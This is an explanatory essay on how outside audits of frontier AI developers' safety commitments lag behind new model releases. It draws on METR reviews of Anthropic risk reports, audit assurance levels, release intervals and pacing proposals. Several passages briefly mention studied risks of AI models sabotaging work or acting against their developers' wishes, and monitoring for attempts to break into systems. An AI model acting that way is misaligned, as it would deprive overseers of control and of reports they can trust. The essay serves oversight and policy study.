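# When verification of past safety commitments lags behind new model releases

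## What is promised, who checks it, and why the check comes late

Companies that build the most capable AI models publicly promise to test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and tell others when something goes wrong. Outsiders can check whether a company keeps these promises only with evidence from inside the company. Gathering that evidence takes months, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. A board, a regulator or a government tester may therefore have to decide on a new model before anyone outside the company knows whether it kept its promises about the previous one.

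In a hypothetical case, a developer releases Model A on 1 January and makes three promises. It will secure the model's weights to a stated standard (the weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model). It will finish testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, before staff use the model or any updated version of it. It will also report safety incidents within 15 days. On 1 July, an outside firm starts checking whether the developer kept these promises from January to June. Model B comes up for review on 1 October, before the firm delivers its report on 15 November.

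Each of the three promises is a *commitment*, meaning a promise about safety or security that a developer states in its own policy, in an agreement or under a law. *Verification* means using evidence to check whether the developer kept a commitment. An *audit* is verification by someone independent of the people who made the commitment, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The outside firm is the *assessor*, and the *reviewer* is whoever decides on Model B or formally comments on it.

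The *audit lag* is the time from the end of the period under check to the assessor's final report. Here it runs from 30 June to 15 November, or four and a half months. The *remaining wait* is the time from the day the reviewer must decide to the day the unfinished audit's report will come out, which is 45 days. The *release interval* is the time between one major release and the next, which is nine months if Model B goes out on the day of its review.

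The delay between an event and the report of it can be longer than these figures suggest. If a thief copied the weights on 2 January, the assessor's report of the theft would appear 317 days later. The audit also leaves out July, August and September, when staff may well have started using Model B, so the reviewer could not learn from the report, even if it were finished by 1 October, whether the developer tested Model B before its staff used it.

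An *open commitment* is one that has fallen due but that nobody has yet verified. All three commitments are open on 1 October, though they fall due in different ways. The security promise applies every day. The testing promise falls due whenever a new version reaches staff. The developer must report each incident within 15 days, so it has until 5 July to report an incident of 20 June, and by then the audit period has closed.

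### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a promise

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or company, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim or commitment is true. It uses "audit" to cover both. When discussing late checks, it is better to keep three activities separate.

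A tester runs a model on tasks to measure what it can do or tends to do. The tester can get results before release because the work requires access to the model but little knowledge of the company's past conduct.

A reviewer of a risk argument reads the developer's case that the danger is low and judges whether the evidence supports it. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI systems, did this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It examined the argument by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. On the question that mattered most, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined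 as anything under 50%. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

None of that shows whether Anthropic secured its weights or met its deadlines. An audit would check those things, using access logs, dated test results and incident records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes compliance (did the company follow its policy?) from adequacy (is the policy good enough?). A developer can keep every promise in a weak policy, or break a promise about a harmless model. If testers find on 1 October that Model B has no dangerous abilities, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the developer left Model A's weights on a badly guarded server in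 March.

So far outsiders have mostly tested models. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside assurance extended to compliance with safety frameworks. Brundage and colleagues also found that assessors concentrated on technical systems, often on the model alone. They do count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but at that level the assessor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. The invented developer, with a full audit under way, is ahead of most real ones, since many real commitments are open because nobody has started to check them.

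### Where commitments come from, and who can act on them

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and promised to invest in safeguards for unreleased model weights. The second promise is hard to audit because almost any investment in security would satisfy it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed further commitments, and the UK government announced that leading developers would publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for measuring and limiting severe risks.

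Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the frameworks cover model weight security, and nine cover when to test and when to halt a deployment. Some of these promises now have legal force because California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

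Much of the wording remains hard to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the median score was 18%. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as weighty as a pause in development. An assessor can tell whether a company broke a promise to report within 15 days, but a company that promises only to consider pausing where appropriate can keep that promise just by discussing a pause.

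Reviewers differ widely in what they can block. A company's board can in principle stop any release, and Gomez and colleagues explain that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes the board or an equivalent body responsible for overseeing systemic risk. But Stelling and colleagues often could not tell from the frameworks who held the final decision or a veto. Some companies have another body besides the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for an external review of the company's risk reports, though the blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

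Government testers have mostly worked by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found problems before release, and that developers then fixed them. But a tester whose access depends on a company's goodwill can only warn and persuade; it cannot block a release. A regulator's powers depend on its statute, which may let it fine a developer for a broken promise without letting it stop the developer's next model.

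### Where the months go

The order of work in an audit is fairly standard. The dates below are invented to fit the example.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing scope and terms | 1–21 July | 21 |
| Arranging access | 22 July–11 August | 21 |
| Fieldwork | 12 August–22 September | 42 |
| Follow-up questions | 23 September–13 October | 21 |
| Company's corrections | 14–31 October | 18 |
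| Redaction and final report | 1–15 November | 15 |

None of this can start until the period ends. No assessor can conclude in April that a developer secured its weights from January to June. This wait is unavoidable for a promise that binds every day, but the testing promise can be checked sooner. The day after staff first use a model, an assessor could compare the date of first use with the date of the test results. An audit that covers all three commitments in one report delays the testing result until the slower checks are finished.

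Setting the scope of a check takes time because the parties must agree on what would count as keeping the promise. Homewood and colleagues describe how a company or its adviser can turn a broad commitment into controls, which are specific measures that an assessor can mark as present or absent. For model weights, these might be a short list of people with permission to copy them and a log of every copy. The vaguer the commitment, the longer this takes, and the assessor may still conclude that it cannot determine compliance. Contracts add to the delay. Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators generally negotiate bespoke, confidential terms, so they must work out most terms again for each engagement. A developer that wants both an accounting firm's methods and an AI specialist's knowledge may have to negotiate two contracts.

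The assessor then needs access to the developer's records, and the developer has a real reason for caution, because the records that would show whether it protected its model weights would also help someone steal them. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. Developers can vet the assessor's staff, mask documents or show them only on company premises, and lawyers may want to oversee what is shared. These precautions all take time to coordinate.

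During fieldwork, the assessor tests a sample of the controls, reads logs and interviews staff. Brundage and colleagues expect such an engagement to take a few weeks at its lightest, and months if the assessor relies on direct evidence instead of the company's word. It takes longer when records are scattered across several teams, or when employees withhold information for fear of retaliation and the assessor has to find it elsewhere.

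The record suggests caution about cutting follow-up questions, even though they look like the easiest stage to cut. Anthropic had written that none of its 16 survey participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for concern. Five of them had at first given more worrying answers, and Anthropic had gone back to them. It emerged only in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. A reviewer who had insisted on a report before that exchange would have received the wrong count.

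The company then sees a draft and corrects factual errors. Brundage and colleagues treat this as a matter of fairness, and want the assessor to document the company's responses so that it cannot quietly influence the conclusion. The company may also change what is under review, which makes the assessment harder. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) wrote one review of the February version and a second of the March version. In an audit of commitments, a company that broke a security commitment in March might repair the gap in October and ask the assessor to describe the repaired system. The report should include the repair, but it should still record that the company broke the commitment in March.

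Redaction is the last step before publication. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, under which Anthropic checked the automated-R&D review before it was published. Anthropic held a general veto for the pilot but removed nothing. By then the work had taken more than seven weeks for one section of one report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards receive the full text and the public a redacted one, so boards would not have to wait for redaction. In the example, a board could read the corrected findings on 1 November, after 31 days instead of 45.

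The developer and the assessor would have saved more time, 42 days, by agreeing on scope and access before 30 June. The report would then have arrived on 4 October, still three days after the review of Model B.

### The reviewer's position on 1 October

By 1 October the assessor has finished its fieldwork and is waiting for answers. It could offer *negative assurance*, a statement that nothing found so far suggests a breach, which is weaker than saying that no breach occurred. The developer's executives could sign an *interim attestation*, a statement made before the audit is finished on whether the company is keeping its commitments.

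The reviewer might also consult an earlier audit, if one exists, but every finding has a *shelf life*, the time for which it still fairly describes the company or model. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. An old finding about how the developer handles incidents may still hold when Model B arrives, but Model A's test results are little guide to how Model B will behave.

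Homewood and colleagues list what a company could do once an assessor has found it in breach: carry on regardless, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. All three options assume that an assessor has already made a finding, which has not happened by 1 October.

There are four possible responses to this situation. The strictest is to hold Model B until the assessor has reported. The second is for a reviewer to grant *provisional approval* based on interim statements. This is conditional permission to go ahead, and it lapses or is reconsidered when the assessor reports. The third is to judge Model B on its own test results and penalise the developer later for any commitment it turns out to have broken. The fourth is to place *embedded assessors*, outsiders with continuing access, inside the company, so that less of the checking has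 to wait for a period to end.

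## How long checks take and how often new models arrive

The invented developer released a new model after nine months, and its assessor reported four and a half months after the audit period closed. Leading developers now release models much more often than every nine months. Few real checks exist to compare with the invented one, but Anthropic publishes dated risk reports and METR publishes dated reviews of them, so we can measure how long checks take from a short record.

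| Subject of the developer's report | Model released | Developer's report | Outside review | Newer Claude models by then include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 22 May and 5 August 2025 | Summer 2025 pilot; METR saw drafts | 28 October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model |
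| Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models (one section of a longer report) | 5 February 2026 | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Mythos Preview, in early access |
| Several risks from models including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Mythos 5 in use by 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July | None requested at publication | Opus 5, released after 15 July |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared 159 days after Anthropic released Opus 4 and 84 days after it released Opus 4.1. "Sabotage" means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe. Some of the time before publication went on exchanges between the two organisations. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some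 of the problems. By then METR had also tested Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, for other purposes.

Anthropic argued that its conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope, and METR agreed. An argument about risk can cover a later model if the two models are similar enough, but a finding about conduct doesn't carry over so easily. For example, confirming that staff tested Opus 4 on time doesn't show whether they tested the next model on time.

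The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report was the quickest, at 30 days. METR took at least 69 days to review the automated-research section, even though it could reuse some confidential material from its earlier work. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, but in March it added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A later review can draw on more evidence, but some of that evidence exists only because the model has already been released.

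By the time the May review appeared, Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of previously unknown software flaws in April. By thezvi's estimate, the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases combined. METR's finding about Opus 4.6 could still be correct, but it would be of little use to a board deciding what to do with Mythos Preview.

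Anthropic published its August 2026 report on 14 August, 30 days after the period it covers ended on 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. No outsider could have begun to review the finished report during those 30 days.

Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). At that pace, an event on 16 July would first appear in a report between mid-November and mid-February, unless the company issued an extra update sooner.

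### The missing audit of commitments

METR's three reviews all examine arguments about risk. No developer or assessor appears to have published a full outside audit of whether Anthropic or any other leading company has kept its commitments.

Like an audit, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a fixed assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. But this report too is about danger, specifically the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes.

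The closest thing to a published compliance check is Anthropic's review of itself. In October 2024, a year after adopting its first Responsible Scaling Policy (its framework for managing catastrophic risk), Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short. It finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Another set was not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

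An audit of commitments should produce findings like these, because a reader can compare each one with a specific promise. But Anthropic published them only on the day a new version of the policy replaced the one it had checked. The new version extended the missed deadline from three months to six, so the old deadline no longer applied by the time outsiders learned that Anthropic had missed it. Anthropic said the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing, which may well be right. In July 2026 Anthropic updated a public summary of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, which is also the company's own account.

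Safety policies now change often enough to complicate an audit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July, an average of one every 34 days. The previous version had lasted 286 days. An assessor checking Anthropic's conduct from January to June 2026 would have to work from five versions, including that earlier one, and a sixth took effect eight days after the period closed.

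Anthropic says most of the changes were small, but the February one was a complete rewrite, and the May one revised the threshold for models that could help produce novel chemical or biological weapons. The rewrite also introduced safety roadmaps, which Anthropic says contain public goals that it will grade itself on, not "hard commitments". Before examining any logs, an assessor would have to determine which statements were promises and when each one applied.

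The same policy offers only limited assurance that anyone outside Anthropic will review its risk reports. Anthropic aims to have independent parties do so, but it lists such a review among its planned safeguards only for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

### How long an audit takes at each level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an assessor's conclusion deserves. They estimated the costs "with very high uncertainty" and, in January 2026, judged when each level would become practical.

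| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months, at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Several years, with continuing access | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

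At level 1, the assessor runs tests on several versions of a model, reads a small amount of internal material and interviews key staff. This can expose dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a company's policy and its paperwork, but not a gap between the paperwork and what staff did. If the invented developer had recorded that it tested Model A before staff used it, a level-1 assessor would normally accept the record.

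An assessor at level 2 looks for direct evidence. This includes reading samples of training and testing logs, examining release checklists and incident records, and rerunning some of the company's own evaluations. The assessor also checks that the model the company tested is the one it deployed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such an audit might conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. That would confirm that the company kept a promise, so level 2 looks like the lowest level at which an outsider could verify commitments about conduct. The assessor could still miss problems in systems outside the sample, or a long-running effort to hide something.

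At Level 3, the assessor can examine any system or decision and review major decisions as the company makes them. Certificates expire automatically when something important changes. Level 4 is meant to catch deliberate deception, even by a well-resourced company with a strong motive to cheat. It would involve checks on the computing hardware, unannounced inspections and several audit teams independent of one another. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control for this level, and think governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

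They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. A board that wants to know whether its company has kept its safety commitments should therefore plan for a check that takes months.

Narrower checks can be quicker. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give limited assurance about one process or emerging problem. An assessor might use one to find out whether staff tested Model A before using it. Such a review would be a poor fit for a whole safety framework, and it depends on a team that already has the method and people in place. Ordinary internal audits typically cover high-risk areas once a year, and Gomez and colleagues found few documented cases of more frequent cycles, even in high-risk industries.

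The audit lag depends on when the assessor starts as well as on how long the engagement takes. An assessor who works for six months while the audited period is still running might report a few weeks after it closes. If the assessor starts after the period closes, as in the invented case, nearly the whole engagement adds to the lag. The durations in the table are therefore closest to the audit lag when a company hires its assessor late.

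### How often developers release models

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days. They took the figure from 2024 data by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and it is now out of date.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and at least two stronger models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, were in use by 15 July, 160 days later. On average, a new model arrived at least every 80 days. The earlier pace was similar. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, followed by Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a new Opus model came out every 86 days on average.

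OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The gaps between releases were 97 and 29 days, an average of 63. These dates are all from 2025, so the average does not measure OpenAI's pace in 2026. Because the gaps were uneven, a two-month audit that began when GPT-5 was released would have finished about five weeks before GPT-5.1, while one that began with GPT-5.1 would have finished about a month after GPT-5.2.

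All these figures depend on which releases count as major. If Sonnet 4.5 is counted along with the Opus models, Anthropic's average for that year falls from 86 days to 65. Which releases should count depends on the promise. A promise to test every new model before staff use it also applies to models that are never released publicly. Model 2 was for internal use only, so a count based on public release dates would miss it.

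Counting releases also treats small and large steps alike. By thezvi's reading of one of Anthropic's capability measures, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5, though he suspected this understated the gap. A reviewer might reasonably rely on an older finding after a step of that size, but refuse to after a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### Counting the releases that overtake an audit

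A simple ratio shows how far a check falls behind:

n = audit lag ÷ release interval

Here n is the average number of new models that the developer releases between the end of the audit period and the assessor's final report. With the invented audit's lag of 138 days and Anthropic's interval of 80 days, n is about 1.7. If releases came at even intervals and the audit period ended at a random point between two of them, the developer would release two models during the lag in roughly seven cases out of ten, and one in the rest.

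When n is below 1, it is the chance that a new model comes out before the report. The invented developer's interval between models was 273 days, so its n was 0.5. It had about an even chance of getting the report before its next model, but the model came out first.

| Check | Lag in days | n for Anthropic (80 days) | n for OpenAI (63 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As quick as METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 30 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
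| Rapid review | 42–56 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.7–0.9 |
| As quick as METR's review of the automated-research section | 69 or more | 0.9 or more | 1.1 or more |
| The invented full audit | 138 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The rows based on METR's reviews probably understate how long an audit of commitments would take. The measured time starts when Anthropic issued its report, with the argument already written down, and METR did not have to search the company's records for broken promises. Even a lag of 20 days would leave a one-in-four chance that Anthropic's next model came out first.

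At the older interval of 110 days, n for the hypothetical audit would have been about 1.3. Faster releases have therefore raised n by more than a third, even though the audit takes the same amount of time.

The ratio also understates the delay for events early in the audit period. In the invented case, a theft on 2 January was reported 317 days later. A developer that releases a model every 80 days would release about four in that time, and its reviewers would approve each one without knowing that someone had stolen the weights.

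A developer that releases a model every 80 days would need between four and five checks a year to cover each one. Based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues, level-1 audits at that rate would cost roughly $1.4 million to $2.7 million a year. That is not far below their figure for continuous access, and the audits would still provide only limited assurance.

### The White House accord

Six large companies are about to try this on a schedule. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The government's later statements list xAI under SpaceX.

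*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page accord. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

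The accord is voluntary and created no new legal requirements. Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed the dates in the White House statement and noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

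| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to review whether it is complying with the accord | 31 January 2027 |
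| Receive the outside auditor's finished report | None set |

A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day has 31 days until the target date for the board meeting. A rapid review takes 42 to 56 days. METR's quickest review took 30 days, and METR already knew Anthropic well. A level-1 audit might just fit if the company had everything ready. A level-2 audit, which could show whether the company had done what it promised, takes months. On the invented audit's timetable, the assessor would spend the first 21 days agreeing on scope and the next 10 arranging access, so fieldwork would not have begun when the committee met.

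The auditor would have little to examine by then anyway, because the minimum standards for the controls are due on the same day as the board meeting. If a company met both deadlines exactly, its directors would be reviewing compliance with standards that had been in force for less than a day.

The January meeting could still be useful, though whether the controls work will have to be assessed later. Directors can confirm from documents whether the company formed the team, signed a contract with an auditor and announced its roadmap. These commitments have dates, and checking them takes an afternoon. The committee could also ask the auditor which period the first report will cover, what evidence it will use and when it will arrive.

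The wording leaves some doubt about what the auditors will check. Under the September text, they assess whether a company's controls are working. In the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by testing models, without checking the company's conduct. The statement assigns the review of compliance with the accord to the board committee.

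Suppose a company reads its obligation in the stricter sense, and its auditor checks how the new controls worked from February to April 2027. If the audit took as long as the invented audit, the report would arrive on 15 September. Agreeing on scope and access before the end of April would bring that forward to 4 August. The September date is 227 days after the January board meeting, and a company that releases models as often as Anthropic would have put out two or three more by then.

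## The case for holding the next release until the check is finished

If an audit won't finish before the reviewer has to decide, the reviewer can postpone the decision. In the running example, Model B would stay off the market until the assessor has reported on the developer's conduct from January to June. This kind of *release hold* can apply to a single developer because it has open commitments. Governments or companies can also slow every developer down so that checks have time to finish before the next model arrives.

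### Why a reviewer might insist on waiting

Holding Model B until the check is finished gives the company a reason to finish it quickly. On 1 October the assessor is waiting for answers to its follow-up questions, and the company will then have 18 days to correct the draft report. If the company can release Model B anyway, it loses nothing by using all 18 days, and if it expects a bad report, it gains by taking longer. Under a hold, each day of corrections delays sales of Model B, so returning the draft in three days would let the company release the model 15 days sooner.

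Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little pressure a developer may feel to account for its safety commitments once its model is out. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that Google made the model freely available on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety report 22 days later. At the Seoul summit, Google had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments. When *Fortune* asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, Google did not answer. Google later mentioned "third party external testers" but, according to PauseAI, had not named them in the technical reports it published up to June.

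Google already knew the answer, so a reviewer with power over the release could probably have obtained it within a day. PauseAI also accuses Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but the evidence for that is weaker. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late.

The other main reason to wait is that some harms are permanent. A government can force a developer to withdraw a model, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026, but nobody can take back stolen weights, or the knowledge of how to grow a pathogen once a terrorist has it. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would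 be unlikely to forget to start again.

An unfinished audit is not itself dangerous AI, so her argument supports holding the release only if the unverified promise guards against something very harmful. A promise to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon clearly qualifies, unlike a promise to publish a quarterly blog post.

### Who wants to slow down, and on what terms

The best-known proposals would slow all the leading developers. In July 2026, employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

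Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). It means that companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, "and for third party evaluators to confirm this". By that definition, a company is moving too fast if outsiders can't finish their checks. But these checks concern whether the models are safe. Amodei leaves verifying commitments to assessors inside the company, and does not make a release wait for their findings.

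On 30 November, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block a model's release, training or internal use, but only if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". A missed reporting deadline would not meet that test on its own. He also proposed a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

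Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause does hold back releases, but Anthropic imposed it on itself and will decide when to lift it.

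On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their second principle, that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", comes closer to a hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but a threshold that nobody else checks does leave each company to judge its own safeguards.

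OpenAI's internal stages are more definite. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Reviews like these give someone a chance to ask for proof that the company has kept its earlier promises, but as OpenAI describes them, they concern the risk from the model.

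On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs cite cyberattacks by AI agents and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. An audit showing that the companies had kept their past promises would not address either concern.

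None of these people asks for the narrower hold on a single developer until an auditor has verified its commitments. Homewood and colleagues come closest by suggesting a delay, but it would start only after an assessor had found a breach.

### A hold needs a cut-off date

A rule against releasing a model while any commitment is unverified would stop releases permanently. The promise to secure model weights applies every day, so there will always be some days that nobody has checked. When the report on January to June arrives on 15 November, nobody has yet verified the 138 days since the end of June, and more days will pass while someone does.

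The rule therefore has to name a period. A regulator might forbid releases until an assessor has reported on the last completed half-year. With a lag of 138 days, the developer could release models only from 15 November to 31 December and from 18 May to 30 June, about six weeks in each half-year. A developer that finishes a model every 80 days would have two or three ready for each window, and its staff would have to review them all at once. If the developer and assessor agreed on scope and access before the half-year ended, the lag would fall to 96 days and each window would last about 12 weeks.

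### What the announced delays achieve

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled the measures in Amodei's second essay. Lifland (2026) gave median estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before research use, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
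| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same group's model, so their result doesn't independently support Lifland's. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares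 the companies to someone driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks a 14-day wait barely slows the car.

For an assessor, though, the useful measure is how many days remain before the company's next step. Six weeks before a training run is enough time for METR's quickest review, which took 30 days, or for the shortest kind of rapid review. A 14-day wait is too short for either, but an assessor could use it to confirm that staff had finished their tests. In 60 to 90 days, an assessor could finish most narrow reviews but not the hypothetical full audit.

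These delays do little to reduce the number of models released before an audit is finished. If Anthropic added six weeks to every interval between models, the average interval would rise from 80 days to 122, and it would release 1.1 new models during the hypothetical audit's lag instead of 1.7. So far Anthropic has announced only one such delay. Its 14-day wait doesn't change the number of models released during the lag, because it restricts research and doesn't affect the release date.

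Outsiders also have to take the training delay on trust. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose such a public deception. An assessor with access to the company's computing records for November and December could settle the question without a whistleblower.

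### What a hold costs, and what it misses

A hold delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before researchers found a cure. Customers may also have to keep using an older model with weaker safeguards, so waiting is not necessarily safer. Whether 45 days is too long depends on how likely a breach is and how much harm it could cause.

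Rivals may not wait while a company holds a release. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 45-day hold would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position.

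This objection is strongest against a hold that applies to one company or has no end date. If every developer faced the same rule, each could shorten its hold by preparing for the audit earlier. In the example, agreeing on scope and access before the end of June would have cut the hold from 45 days to three. Competition would then give companies a reason to speed up their audits. A hold on US companies would not bind Chinese ones. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, so a hold might leave them with less to copy.

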